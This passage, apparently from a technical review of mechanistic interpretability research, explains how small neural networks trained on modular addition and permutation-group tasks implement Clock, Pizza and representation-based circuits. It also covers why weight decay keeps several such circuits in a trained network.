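This puts the right answer first if a and b are more than a quarter of a turn apart on the main circle, and last if they are closer together. For p = 59, only 30 of the 59 possible differences between a and b are large enough, so one accompanying circle could never be right on more than about half the questions, however precisely the network computed it. Unlike the main circles, it is a partial circuit even in theory. When one accompanying circle was isolated in the trained network, the formula accounted for over 97% of the variance in the logits.

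All six circles together give 100% accuracy, so the accompanying circles correct the last few errors. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles form early in training and that weight decay later prunes most of their influence on the output.

### Training with one, two or three circles

Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on a network without attention. The network encoded each number modulo 59 in 128 dimensions, placed the two encodings side by side and passed them through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Three to five circles usually survived training. They tracked the test loss over 30,000 training steps while keeping only one, two or three circles. The network failed with one circle, still had a high loss with two and came close to zero loss with three. They concluded that circles "have to collaborate" to reduce the loss.

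In an appendix, Ding and colleagues asked what a network can learn if it starts with fewer circles. They trained a network normally and noted which circles ended up strongest. Then they went back to the same starting encoding, deleted all but one or two circles, and trained again.

| Circles left in the starting encoding | Result of training |
|---|---|
| The strongest one | other circles came back, and the network ended with four |
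| The strongest two | the network used only these two, with a loss near 10⁻⁷ |
| One or two chosen at random | at least three circles in the end |

Training with only the two strongest circles was faster than training with the full encoding, so the task does not require three. Ding and colleagues suspect that the third is redundant and that the network tends to learn it anyway for some reason. None of their runs produced a network with only one circle.

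The two experiments measure different things. Removing circles from a finished network tests weights that were trained to work with three or more circles. The weights for each frequency can produce errors that the other frequencies correct, so removing the other frequencies exposes those errors in the answers. A network trained with two circles would have learned weights that avoid them. An isolation test can therefore show that a circle is incomplete in one particular network, but not that a circle of that frequency is incomplete in every network.

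Isolating a circle may also distort the logits. A neuron whose circle has been removed no longer responds to the inputs, but it still outputs a constant if its bias (a constant added to its weighted inputs) is positive. The output weights turn this into a fixed bonus that favours the same answers on every question. A single frequency separates the correct answer from its neighbours by only a narrow margin, so a small bonus could give a neighbour the highest logit, and the errors would depend on a + b. The isolated Clock circles showed this kind of dependence, so their logits may understate what a single circle could do without the distortion.

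Spare neurons are different from spare frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Ordinary training concentrated the output weights on the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Rescaling the training signal to be equally large for every neuron raised the figure to 254. Both networks used the same kind of algorithm, and for both, a fitted trigonometric formula alone gave the right answer to every test question. Deleting neurons at random reduced accuracy less in the networks that spread the work more evenly. This robustness shows only that many neurons share the work, not that there are spare frequencies, because a circuit that uses a single frequency could also be robust to losing neurons.

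### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard the frequencies as parts of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which explains why the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 together determine the hour in the earlier clock example. The theorem applies to any n that splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, such as the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the answer is the one number that the cosets have in common.

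A frequency that shares a divisor greater than 1 with n computes only the answer's remainder modulo a smaller number. With n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron with that wave responds identically to 1, 7 and 13. A whole cluster at frequency 11 gives eleven answers the same top score, and a cluster at frequency 33 separates only odd numbers from even ones. These clusters are clearly partial circuits, since more precise weights would not break the ties. Networks trained modulo 66 learned such frequencies more often than other frequencies.

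A prime has no divisors to exploit, but something similar still happens. With n = 67, a wave of frequency 11 almost repeats every six numbers, because 67/11 is about 6.09. On that circle, numbers six apart are neighbours. A neuron that responds most strongly to 20 responds slightly less to 14 and 26, and less again to 8 and 32. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. Formally, it is the set

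{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of steps in each direction and d is the difference between neighbours on the circle, which one finds by solving d · f = 1 modulo n for frequency f.

In the example with p = 11, neighbours on the frequency 3 circle are 4 apart. If the right answer is 7, the three highest-scoring candidates are 3, 7 and 0 at frequency 3, and 6, 7 and 8 at frequency 1. Only 7 is in both sets. The network adds scores and never explicitly computes this overlap, but the right answer scores near the top on every circle, while each wrong answer scores lower on some of them.

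McCracken and colleagues define the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a template for an algorithm. The algorithm uses about log n random frequencies, gives each a cluster of wave-shaped neurons that respond to different approximate cosets, and adds up the clusters' outputs. Both the Clock and the Pizza fit the template. In the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, the cluster at frequency 15 responds most strongly to numbers four apart, because 59/15 is close to 4.

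McCracken and colleagues prove that every wave-shaped neuron in the first layer is active only on an approximate coset. This is weak evidence for a shared algorithm because the definition is so broad. A wave is positive along one arc of its circle, and any run of neighbours on the circle counts as an approximate coset, so every wave meets the definition, which they acknowledge makes the proof simple. The case for a shared algorithm depends more on their finding that the neurons are waves. They trained fully connected networks with one to four layers under many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, test accuracy stayed at 100% over a large part of the range they tested. Transformers with more than one layer needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

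### How many frequencies are enough?

A second theorem concerns the number of frequencies. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and sums the Clock scores at equal strength. According to the theorem, the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½, the condition becomes m > ln n. Since ln n is 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113, five random frequencies are enough in both cases to give at least an even chance of a margin above 0.78.

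In their proof, McCracken and colleagues replace each cosine near its peak with a parabola, which turns the margin into a squared distance. They then estimate the share of frequency choices that would leave some wrong answer too close to the right one. That share falls rapidly as m grows, which produces the logarithm. The parabola always overstates how much score a wrong answer loses, so the result is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee, and they call part of the argument heuristic.

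The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but no fixed number is enough as n grows. With n = 113 and any two frequencies, dividing each circle into ten equal arcs gives 100 combinations of arcs for 113 possible answers, so two answers must share an arc on both circles. Those two answers are less than a tenth of a turn apart on each circle, so when one is right, the other scores at least 1.62 out of 2. No pair of frequencies can therefore have a margin above 0.38. For any n above 10,000, the same argument with arcs of a hundredth of a turn lowers the limit to 0.004. Each additional frequency multiplies the number of combinations, so the number of frequencies has to grow roughly with the logarithm of n to keep the answers apart.

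McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks trained on moduli from 3 to 4,999, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. The number of frequencies grew with the modulus, closely following a logarithmic curve. But the training settings also changed with the modulus. In the fully connected networks, weight decay fell from 0.005 for modulus 3 to 0.0000005 for modulus 4,999. Ding and colleagues found that weaker weight decay leaves more circles, so some of the growth may come from the change in weight decay.

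The logarithm also doesn't describe every network. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding learn all n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a trainable encoding or an extra layer reduces the number so much. Deeper networks also had larger margins with fewer frequencies, so the sum of cosines can't fully explain the margin in those networks.

With all frequencies present, the role of a single one becomes small. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studied a network for p = 23 whose 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and describes the combined output as a flawed indicator function, meaning one that is high for the right answer and low elsewhere, with some exceptions. For neurons that square their inputs, one can work out the exceptions from the Pizza formula, in which the distance factor is then squared as well:

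cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

Summed over all frequencies, each term becomes a single spike. The tallest is at the right answer, and two others, half as high, are at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the tallest spike would be at 8, with false peaks at 6 and 10. The sum no longer has the wide range of answers that score almost as high as the best one, which each frequency produces by itself.

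### An ensemble or one algorithm?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that each attempt the whole task and combine their scores, so that their separate mistakes cancel out. Zhong and colleagues describe the circles in their networks this way, as variants of an algorithm that run in parallel and correct one another's errors. There is a good case for this description, since in theory each main circle does the whole task, and even the Pizza circle, when isolated, was nearly twenty times as accurate as guessing. In another attention-free network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, almost every hidden unit contributed to just one circle, and the circles operated independently with little interference.

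The best evidence that each frequency is a complete circuit is that networks with a single frequency exist. McCracken and colleagues found some, but only rarely and with training settings at the edge of the range they searched. These networks had an average margin of 2.82. If both neighbours of the right answer trail it by that much and all other answers are far behind, as the Clock formula predicts, the right answer gets a probability of about 89%. Such a network is accurate but has a much higher loss than the usual networks with several frequencies. Ding and colleagues failed to produce a single-frequency network, but since such networks exist, this was probably because of their settings.

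Other results fit better with the frequencies being parts of one algorithm. In networks modulo 66, the frequencies that compute remainders and the accompanying circles can't do the task alone, however well the network implements them. The choice of frequencies also looks coordinated. In 100,000 runs modulo 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. This makes sense if frequencies have to complement one another, because a frequency and its double add little to each other, as the p = 11 example shows. However, networks modulo 91 had no preference for frequencies that give exact remainders, even though 91 is 7 × 13. Networks modulo 66 did, so the analogy with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is looser than its name suggests.

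McCracken and colleagues also deleted neurons cluster by cluster in one network modulo 91. The network contained small clusters of four neurons each, whose waves mixed several frequencies. Deleting every neuron in such a cluster barely changed the accuracy. The cluster is therefore dispensable, but that is no evidence that it could do the task alone, since a part that only adjusts the margin is dispensable too.

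The growth of the margin in the p = 11 example doesn't favour either description. Two frequencies with a margin of 0.159 each have a joint margin of 1.301. Complementary parts could explain this growth, but the margin also grows in any ensemble whose members confuse the right answer with different wrong ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. One frequency is a complete circuit if p is prime, the weights are exact, and the circuit only has to rank the right answer first. If the circuit must also reach the very low loss of a normally trained network, one frequency is not enough in nearly every case researchers have examined. In the trained Pizza network, a single circle does not meet even the easier standard. A frequency is more accurately called a partial circuit in most of these networks, but the figure for a single Clock circle is missing, so there may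 be exceptions.

A group of frequencies may be a better unit to count. Ding and colleagues showed that two well-chosen circles can be a complete circuit, so a network with six frequencies might contain two complete circuits with no frequency in common. But if any three of the six are enough, there are ten ways to split them into two working groups, and nothing in the network distinguishes one split from another, as with the ten interchangeable neurons.

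## Can different algorithms run side by side in one network?

Every frequency in a network for modular addition uses the same algorithm with different numbers. A network could also mix algorithms, for instance by using the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. Finding out whether any network does this requires a way to recognize each algorithm in trained weights, which never match either formula exactly. Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for this.

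### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's gradients with respect to the two encoded inputs. Each gradient lists the rates at which the logit changes as each coordinate of that encoding changes. A Pizza network works with the sum of the encodings, so the same small change to either encoding has the same effect, and the two gradients are equal. The Clock multiplies the encodings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a single circle, the gradient of the Clock's logit for an answer c points at angle w(c − b) for input a and at angle w(c − a) for input b. The cosine of the angle between them is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs of inputs.

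Zhong and colleagues average this cosine over 100 random choices of a, b and c. An exact Pizza network would score 1 and an exact Clock network close to 0. Their Pizza network scored 0.994 and their Clock network 0.334, so even their standard example of the Clock did not match the formula closely.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of the right answers. In the Pizza formula, these logits depend only on a − b. Zhong and colleagues group the questions by a − b, compute the standard deviation of the logits within each group, and divide the average of these by the standard deviation over all questions. The result is 0 if a − b fully determines the logit, and close to 1 if a − b does not help predict it. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Typical values run from 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for the Clock.

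Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock, which gives every right answer the same logit, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. In a real Clock network, it measures the leftover irregularity in those logits, and a high value means only that the irregularity does not follow a − b. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat a low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and use a high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

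### Turning attention up and down

They used these measures to study what happens between the two kinds of network. They replaced each attention pattern M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J gives every symbol the same weight and α, the attention rate, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the heads can only add the encodings, and at α = 1 attention works normally. They trained one-layer transformers with random attention rates, some at a fixed width of 128 (the number of coordinates in each encoding) and others at random widths from 32 to 512.

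Networks with a low attention rate mostly became Pizzas, and those with a high rate mostly became Clocks. When Zhong and colleagues plotted attention rate against width, the boundary was almost a straight line, with wider networks needing a higher attention rate to become Clocks. They suggest that extra width helps the layers of neurons more than it helps attention, since a head still scales what it copies by a single number. A network with full attention can also become a Pizza, and they obtained one at a width of 1,024 after several tries.

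"The Clock and the Pizza" raises the possibility that a network could run both algorithms at once, but doesn't report a confirmed case. Under the heading "Possibly hybrid algorithms", it argues that a continuous change from Pizza to Clock suggests there are networks in between, where some principal components could act as a Clock and others as a Pizza. The parallel mechanisms it does demonstrate are several copies of the Pizza. Its abstract mentions "parallel implementations of multiple such algorithms", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the paper found mixed networks.

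An intermediate score is weak evidence of a mixture, because both measures describe the network as a whole. The score could arise because half the circles are Clocks and half are Pizzas, or because every circle is halfway between. Measuring each circle separately would distinguish these cases. The network of Nanda and colleagues would be a good test, since its attention heads multiplied at only two of its five frequencies.

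The two algorithms might also be present at the same time during only part of training. In a network with full attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern in the logits that appeared early in training and gradually faded. Perhaps a Clock formed beside a Pizza and replaced it, as generalizing circuits replace memorized answers. But a single mechanism that slowly changed would produce the same change in the logits.

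### Networks that are neither

These results cover a minority of the trained networks. Before drawing the boundary, Zhong and colleagues excluded every network whose encodings did not form clean circles. Their test, circularity, measures how closely each of the encodings' first four principal components follows a wave of a single frequency. A perfect match scores 1, and they required at least 0.995.

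Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed, although all of them had reached 100% accuracy on unseen questions. The share was 9.95% for transformers with two layers, 11.55% for three and 6.08% for four. In some of the remaining networks the numbers lay along a line, and in others they traced a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

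The figures probably overstate how many networks use some third algorithm. The threshold is strict, and if two circles are about equally strong, each principal component can contain both frequencies. A plot of the components then looks like a tangled curve, even though the encodings consist of two perfect circles. This wouldn't explain the lines. Still, most of the successful networks in the largest comparison remain unexplained, so nobody can say how often networks mix algorithms for modular addition.

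### The case that there is only one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, a group that includes several of the researchers behind the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, argue in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are instances of one mechanism. The group's longer paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025, ICLR 2026), goes further and concludes that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

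The argument starts from a model of what a neuron in the first layer receives before the ReLU. In a "simple neuron", this is one wave in a plus one wave in b, at the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron but differ between neurons. The group's main theorem specifies how the shape formed by the inputs to a whole frequency cluster depends on these phases.

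If φ = ψ in every neuron, two numbers determine the input to every neuron in the cluster, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs (a, b) they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, four numbers are needed, the cosine and sine of wa and of wb. These form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with a separate point for each pair. Pairs whose two members are opposite each other on a clock face all fall at the centre of the disc but at different points on the torus.

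A Clock would need cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) instead, which map all pairs (a, b) with the same sum to the same point on a circle. Simple neurons can't compute these before the ReLU, because cos(w(a + b)) contains products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The theorem therefore excludes the Clock almost by assumption, and whether it applies to trained networks depends on whether their neurons are simple.

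To test this, the group first took two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. In one frequency cluster of each, two principal components captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. Plotted on those components, the points filled a disc in both networks. A Clock would also need only two components, but its points would lie on a circle.

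The group then trained four kinds of networks: transformers with constant attention, transformers with normal attention, networks that add the encodings, and networks that place them side by side. The paper gives 703 as the total number of networks in its main text, but as the number of each kind in an appendix. For every neuron, the group recorded the input pair that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. In the networks that add, all neurons peaked on that line. In both kinds of transformer, most peaks were on or near it, and in the side-by-side networks they were scattered everywhere.

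The group compared whole collections of networks using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are the same. They also applied it to the older measures, which they computed over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample.

| Networks compared | Location of peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and normal attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
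| Adding and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Adding and normal attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Adding and side by side | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of transformer are the closest pair in every column of the table. They are nearly identical in the location of peaks, but their difference in gradient symmetricity is more than half as large as that between the two most dissimilar kinds. An appendix to *On the geometry and topology of representations* calls this difference "very strong". Many individual networks have overlapping scores, so neither older measure can reliably identify the kind of transformer. But the measures detect a real average difference, which the group attributes to how far the phases φ and ψ drift apart.

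A final test counted holes, since a disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two kinds of loop. Across 100 networks of each kind and depth, the first layer was mostly a disc in both kinds of transformer and a torus in the side-by-side networks. Later layers moved toward a circle in all three kinds of network. This test is coarse, because two discs have the same number of holes even if they handle nearly opposite pairs very differently.

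There is good evidence that Clock and Pizza transformers start from much the same disc, but weaker evidence that they contain no Clock at all. According to another appendix, a few neurons in the transformers with normal attention combine the simple form with a second term, at the same frequency, that depends on a + b. Attention therefore does some of the multiplication that defines the Clock, though only weakly. These neurons are closer to a demonstrated mixture of the two algorithms than anything in the original paper, and the mixture is within a frequency cluster, where nobody had proposed looking for one.

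In the shorter text, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead write that both kinds of transformer contain both motifs, with Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and in the logits. On this reading, Pizza and Clock are successive stages of one computation, and much of the dispute is about which part of the network to examine. This reading also fits the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, whose logits nevertheless looked more like a Clock's.

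### Rearranging cards

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks, combining the elements of a group, in which the candidate mechanisms differ more. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. The rotations of a circle by whole steps form a group, and combining them is modular addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards also form a group. Doing one rearrangement after another still gives a rearrangement, but unlike with rotations, the order usually matters.

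A representation assigns each operation a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For modular addition, each frequency w gives a representation in which the matrix for a rotates the plane by the angle wa. A representation is irreducible if it can't be broken up into smaller ones. The card group has six of these besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The smallest is the sign, a single number that is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices, and the other four range from 4×4 to 6×6.

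Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks by the same steps for every group. The network looks up matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and then multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c. The score for c is the trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when multiplying by all three matrices changes nothing, as happens when c is correct. For rotations, this score is twice the Clock's cosine.

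Different representations give the wrong answers different scores. The traces below are for the card group, with equal strength for both representations.

| Candidate answer | Sign | Standard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Two cards exchanged | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three cards moved round in a cycle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any other | 1 or −1 | 0 or −1 | at most 1 |

The sign alone leaves 60 answers tied for first place, so it is a partial circuit. The standard representation alone ranks the right answer first with a margin of 2. Adding the sign raises the margin to 3 because the sign lowers the scores of the closest wrong answers.

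Chughtai and colleagues found this pair in their main network, which had 128 neurons and trained on 40% of the table. Seven neurons dealt only with the sign, 119 only with the standard representation, and two were always off. Deleting the product of the standard matrices from the neurons' activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the sign's product raised it only to 0.0009, so the network still gave right answers a probability of about 99.9%. The network was therefore running one complete circuit and one dispensable partial circuit side by side, and the traces explain what each contributed. The sign appeared after about 250 passes through the data, and the standard representation after about 50,000.

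In 50 runs with different random starting weights, networks usually learned two representations, typically these two, but some learned more. Transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks without attention. Late in training, some networks with few neurons dropped the sign representation and learned a larger one instead.

The runs with more than two non-trivial representations are the most interesting for redundancy. Every representation of the card group except the sign and the trivial one gives each rearrangement its own matrix, so each can identify the right answer alone. A network with three non-trivial representations must therefore contain at least two circuits that could in principle solve the task alone, using quite different matrices. But Chughtai and colleagues counted a representation as present if the correlation between its traces and the logits was above 0.005,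 so some of those circuits may be very weak. They ran their detailed ablations on the network with only the sign and standard representations.

### The same networks, explained by elimination

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, a 2024 paper by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, describes a different algorithm in the same kind of network. The algorithm uses cosets. With numbers, the members of a coset share a remainder. With cards, a typical coset contains the 24 rearrangements that put a given card in a given place. According to the summary in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), Stander and colleagues found that the two inputs to a neuron cancel when the right answer belongs to one such coset. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the logits of answers outside the coset relative to those inside.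 The network would then find the answer by elimination, without needing matrices.

Wu and colleagues set out to reconcile the two accounts. They noticed that the matrices in a trained network shuffle a small set of points. For the standard representation, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each card. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points.

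Wu and colleagues' formula for the circuit can be explained with cards. Suppose the task is to apply rearrangement y and then x. The circuit assigns each of the five places a different number. The neuron for "card 1 ends in place 2" takes the number of the place from which x moves a card to place 2, and subtracts the number of the place where y puts card 1. If the two places are the same, card 1 ends in place 2, the difference is zero, and the neuron stays off. If they differ, the neuron is active only when the difference is positive, and its output weights then lower the logits of all the rearrangements that put card 1 in place 2, relative to the rest.

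No neuron lowers the right answer's score in this way. Every wrong answer's score is lowered if the five places have different numbers, because the differences for its five cards add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive. The circuit thus works by elimination, as Stander and colleagues thought. It also closely matches the matrix account. If every misplaced card lowered the score by one point, the right answer would score 4, an answer with two cards misplaced would score 2, and one with three misplaced would score 1. These are the traces of the standard representation. In the actual circuit, the reduction varies with the numbers of the places.

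The card group has two irreducible representations with four rows, but in the earlier results networks learned the standard one much more often. The same counting explains why, since the smallest complete circuit for the standard representation takes 25 neurons and the smallest for the other takes 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with a method stricter than ablation. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed explanation and return a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A program can also compute this minimum without an explanation by trying every question, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the guarantee faster to compute without making it much lower. On 100 networks for the card group, trying every question took 2.20 seconds on average. The program based on shuffled points took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks,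 but it guaranteed nothing for most of the others. The program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh.

Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. In some, the numbers of the places differed between neurons, and in others, certain pairs of points had no neuron. However, all 100 networks had neurons that fitted both earlier descriptions. Ablation had not distinguished between these descriptions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander's team on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and the results were qualitatively similar.

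Two published algorithms for one task turned out to be partial descriptions of the same neurons. These networks do contain several parallel circuits of the kind Wu and colleagues describe. Each circuit has its own representation and its own set of points, and the circuits' contributions add up in the logits.

### Addition and multiplication in ab + b

A network may also need different operations to answer a single question. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on formulas such as ab + b modulo 97, with 30% of the questions in the training set. They then searched the weights for patterns found in networks trained on simpler tasks. Networks trained on addition rely on a few strong frequencies, while those trained on multiplication use all frequencies about equally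 but favour cosine waves over sine waves.

Furuta and colleagues defined a measure for each pattern. The first is the share of waves with more than half the strength of the strongest, which is low for addition. The second is the balance between cosine and sine at each frequency, which is low for multiplication. They report that both patterns coexist in the network for ab + b, and that formulas that factor into simpler ones often produce such a superposition.

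The two patterns could be the addition and multiplication steps of a single algorithm for ab + b, rather than two separate algorithms. A network could multiply a by b and then add b or, since ab + b equals (a + 1) · b, add 1 to a and then multiply by b. It could also use both methods. The patterns alone can't show which it uses, but removing each one and seeing which answers change might.

### When do two algorithms count as different?

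For a prime modulus, addition and multiplication are nearly the same task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses the fact that the nonzero numbers modulo p are all powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third in this list, and adding those positions gives the position of their product, the fifth entry, which is 5. This matches the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. A network that places the numbers round a circle in this order can multiply with the Clock.

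This also accounts for the pattern that Furuta and colleagues found. By a classical result of number theory, a circle in the new order contains every ordinary frequency at equal strength, so an ordinary Fourier transform makes one circle look like many waves. Their experiments with frozen weights fit this explanation. When they trained a network on multiplication using frozen encodings from an addition network, learning became harder. When they instead froze the rest of the network and let it learn new encodings, it learned faster than usual in some settings. The two tasks use different encodings but can share much of the rest of the network.

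Whether one network runs several algorithms therefore depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. In broad terms, the Clock, the Pizza, multiplication and the card circuits all turn the inputs into something like rotations, combine them and compare the result with each answer. By that standard, every network in this section whose mechanism researchers have worked out runs one algorithm. If an algorithm includes the particular matrices, the sign and standard representations count as two algorithms in one network, but so do any two frequencies in a modular addition network.

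The more useful test of redundancy is whether two mechanisms fail on different questions or depend on different weights. The sign and standard circuits pass this test because they confuse the right answer with different wrong ones and use separate neurons. A Clock circle and a Pizza circle in the same network would also pass, even if both began with the same disc, because only the Pizza circle would have trouble with nearly opposite inputs. A running total and the formula n(n + 1)/2 differ far more, since they share no intermediate quantities. No experiment on these small networks has found two complete circuits that different in a single network.

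## Why does training keep several circuits instead of one?

A network could do modular addition with one frequency, but trained networks usually keep three or more, and networks trained on the card group usually keep two representations. Weight decay penalizes the weights that each extra circuit needs. Whether this leads training to keep only the most efficient circuit depends on how fast the penalty grows as a circuit gets stronger, and on whether the same wrong answers score close to the right one in each circuit.

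### What a stronger circuit costs

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a transfer of weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one. A memorizing circuit needs extra weight for almost every new training example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while the efficiency of a generalizing circuit stays the same. Below a critical training set size, the memorizing circuit is more efficient. They confirmed two predictions of this account. A network that had grokked went back to memorizing when they continued training it on a much smaller set. Near the critical size, one network ended with 83% test accuracy, which they attribute to a mixture of both circuits.

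To find out when training should end in a mixture, they built a simple model. Each circuit has a strength w, which multiplies its logits, and a norm P, the square root of the sum of its squared weights when w is 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Making a circuit w times as strong therefore means multiplying its weights by w^(1/κ). The weight decay penalty depends on the squared norm, so it becomes

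w^(2/κ) · P².

With κ = 3, doubling every weight makes a circuit eight times as strong and quadruples the penalty. With κ = 1, the same gain in strength multiplies the penalty by 64.

Now suppose that N identical circuits, each with P = 1, share a total strength W equally. Each has strength W/N, and the total penalty is

N · (W/N)^(2/κ) = W^(2/κ) · N^(1 − 2/κ).

For κ below 2, the exponent of N is negative, so every extra circuit lowers the penalty. For κ above 2, the exponent is positive, and any split, even or uneven, has a higher penalty than one circuit with all the strength. At κ = 2, the number of circuits makes no difference. Splitting a circuit of strength 1 into equal halves changes the penalty from 1 to 0.5 for κ = 1, and from 1 to 1.26 for κ = 3.

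Theorem D.4 in the paper extends this to circuits with different norms. When κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)), so identical circuits end up equally strong, as in the derivation above. When κ is 2 or more, every circuit less efficient than the best one ends up with zero strength. The theorem doesn't determine how equally efficient circuits split the strength in this range. For identical circuits, which are always equally efficient, the formula for N circuits shows that one circuit ends up with all the strength when κ is above 2, and that every split is equally good when κ is exactly 2.

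Varma and colleagues illustrated grokking with a simulation in which κ was 1.2 and the memorizing circuit had twice the norm of the generalizing one. According to the theorem, the memorizing circuit should end with an eighth of the generalizing circuit's strength. But a neural network with hidden neurons has at least two layers of weights, which makes κ = 1.2 an odd choice. With κ = 2 or more, the theorem seems to rule out mixtures of unequal circuits. Yet when Varma and colleagues trained networks for modular addition on sets of different sizes, the balance between the two circuits shifted smoothly over six orders of magnitude, as it should in the sharing case. They measured the memorizing circuit only as the part of the logits that the Clock formula didn't explain, and they warn that this underestimates it.

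One reason for the mismatch may be that the model gives each circuit its own weights in every layer, whereas real circuits can share some layers. Replacing a single ReLU neuron with two copies, and dividing all incoming and outgoing weights by √2, leaves the output and the sum of squared weights unchanged, however deep the network is. The penalty behaves as if κ were 2 because only two sets of weights change. If two neurons already respond identically and only their outgoing weights can change, splitting the output between them halves the penalty on those weights, as if κ were 1. The relevant κ is closer to the number of layers in which the circuits have separate weights than to the depth of the network.

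### Why different frequencies can be worth their cost

The theorem also assumes that all circuits produce the same logits on the training data. This is true of copies of one circuit, but circuits with different frequencies produce different logits, so their joint margin can exceed the sum of their separate margins.

A calculation for p = 11 illustrates the effect on the penalty. It does not use a trained network, and it assumes the exact Clock formula, equal strengths, P = 1 for every frequency, and separate weights for each frequency in all κ layers. Frequency 1 alone has a margin of 0.159 at strength 1, so it needs a strength of 6.30 to reach a margin of 1. For κ = 3, the penalty is then 6.30^(2/3), or 3.41. Frequencies 1 and 3 together reach the same margin with a strength of only 0.77 each.

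| Frequencies | Penalty for κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.51 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.91 | 1.60 | 2.13 |

At κ = 3, splitting one circuit into two identical ones would raise the penalty by 26%, but adding a suitable second frequency halves it. Further changes reduce it little. The penalty is 1.60 with all five frequencies, and 1.52 with only frequencies 1 and 3 at unequal strengths (0.53 and 0.80 respectively). At κ = 4, the penalty is clearly higher with five equal frequencies than with two.

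The same pattern appears with a larger modulus. For p = 59 and κ = 3, the cost of a single frequency is about 31. The cost of the three main circles in the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues would be about 2.9 if they followed the Clock formula at equal strength. For all 29 frequencies, it would be 3.0. So even a steep preference for few circuits is compatible with several frequencies, though it gives no reason to keep dozens.

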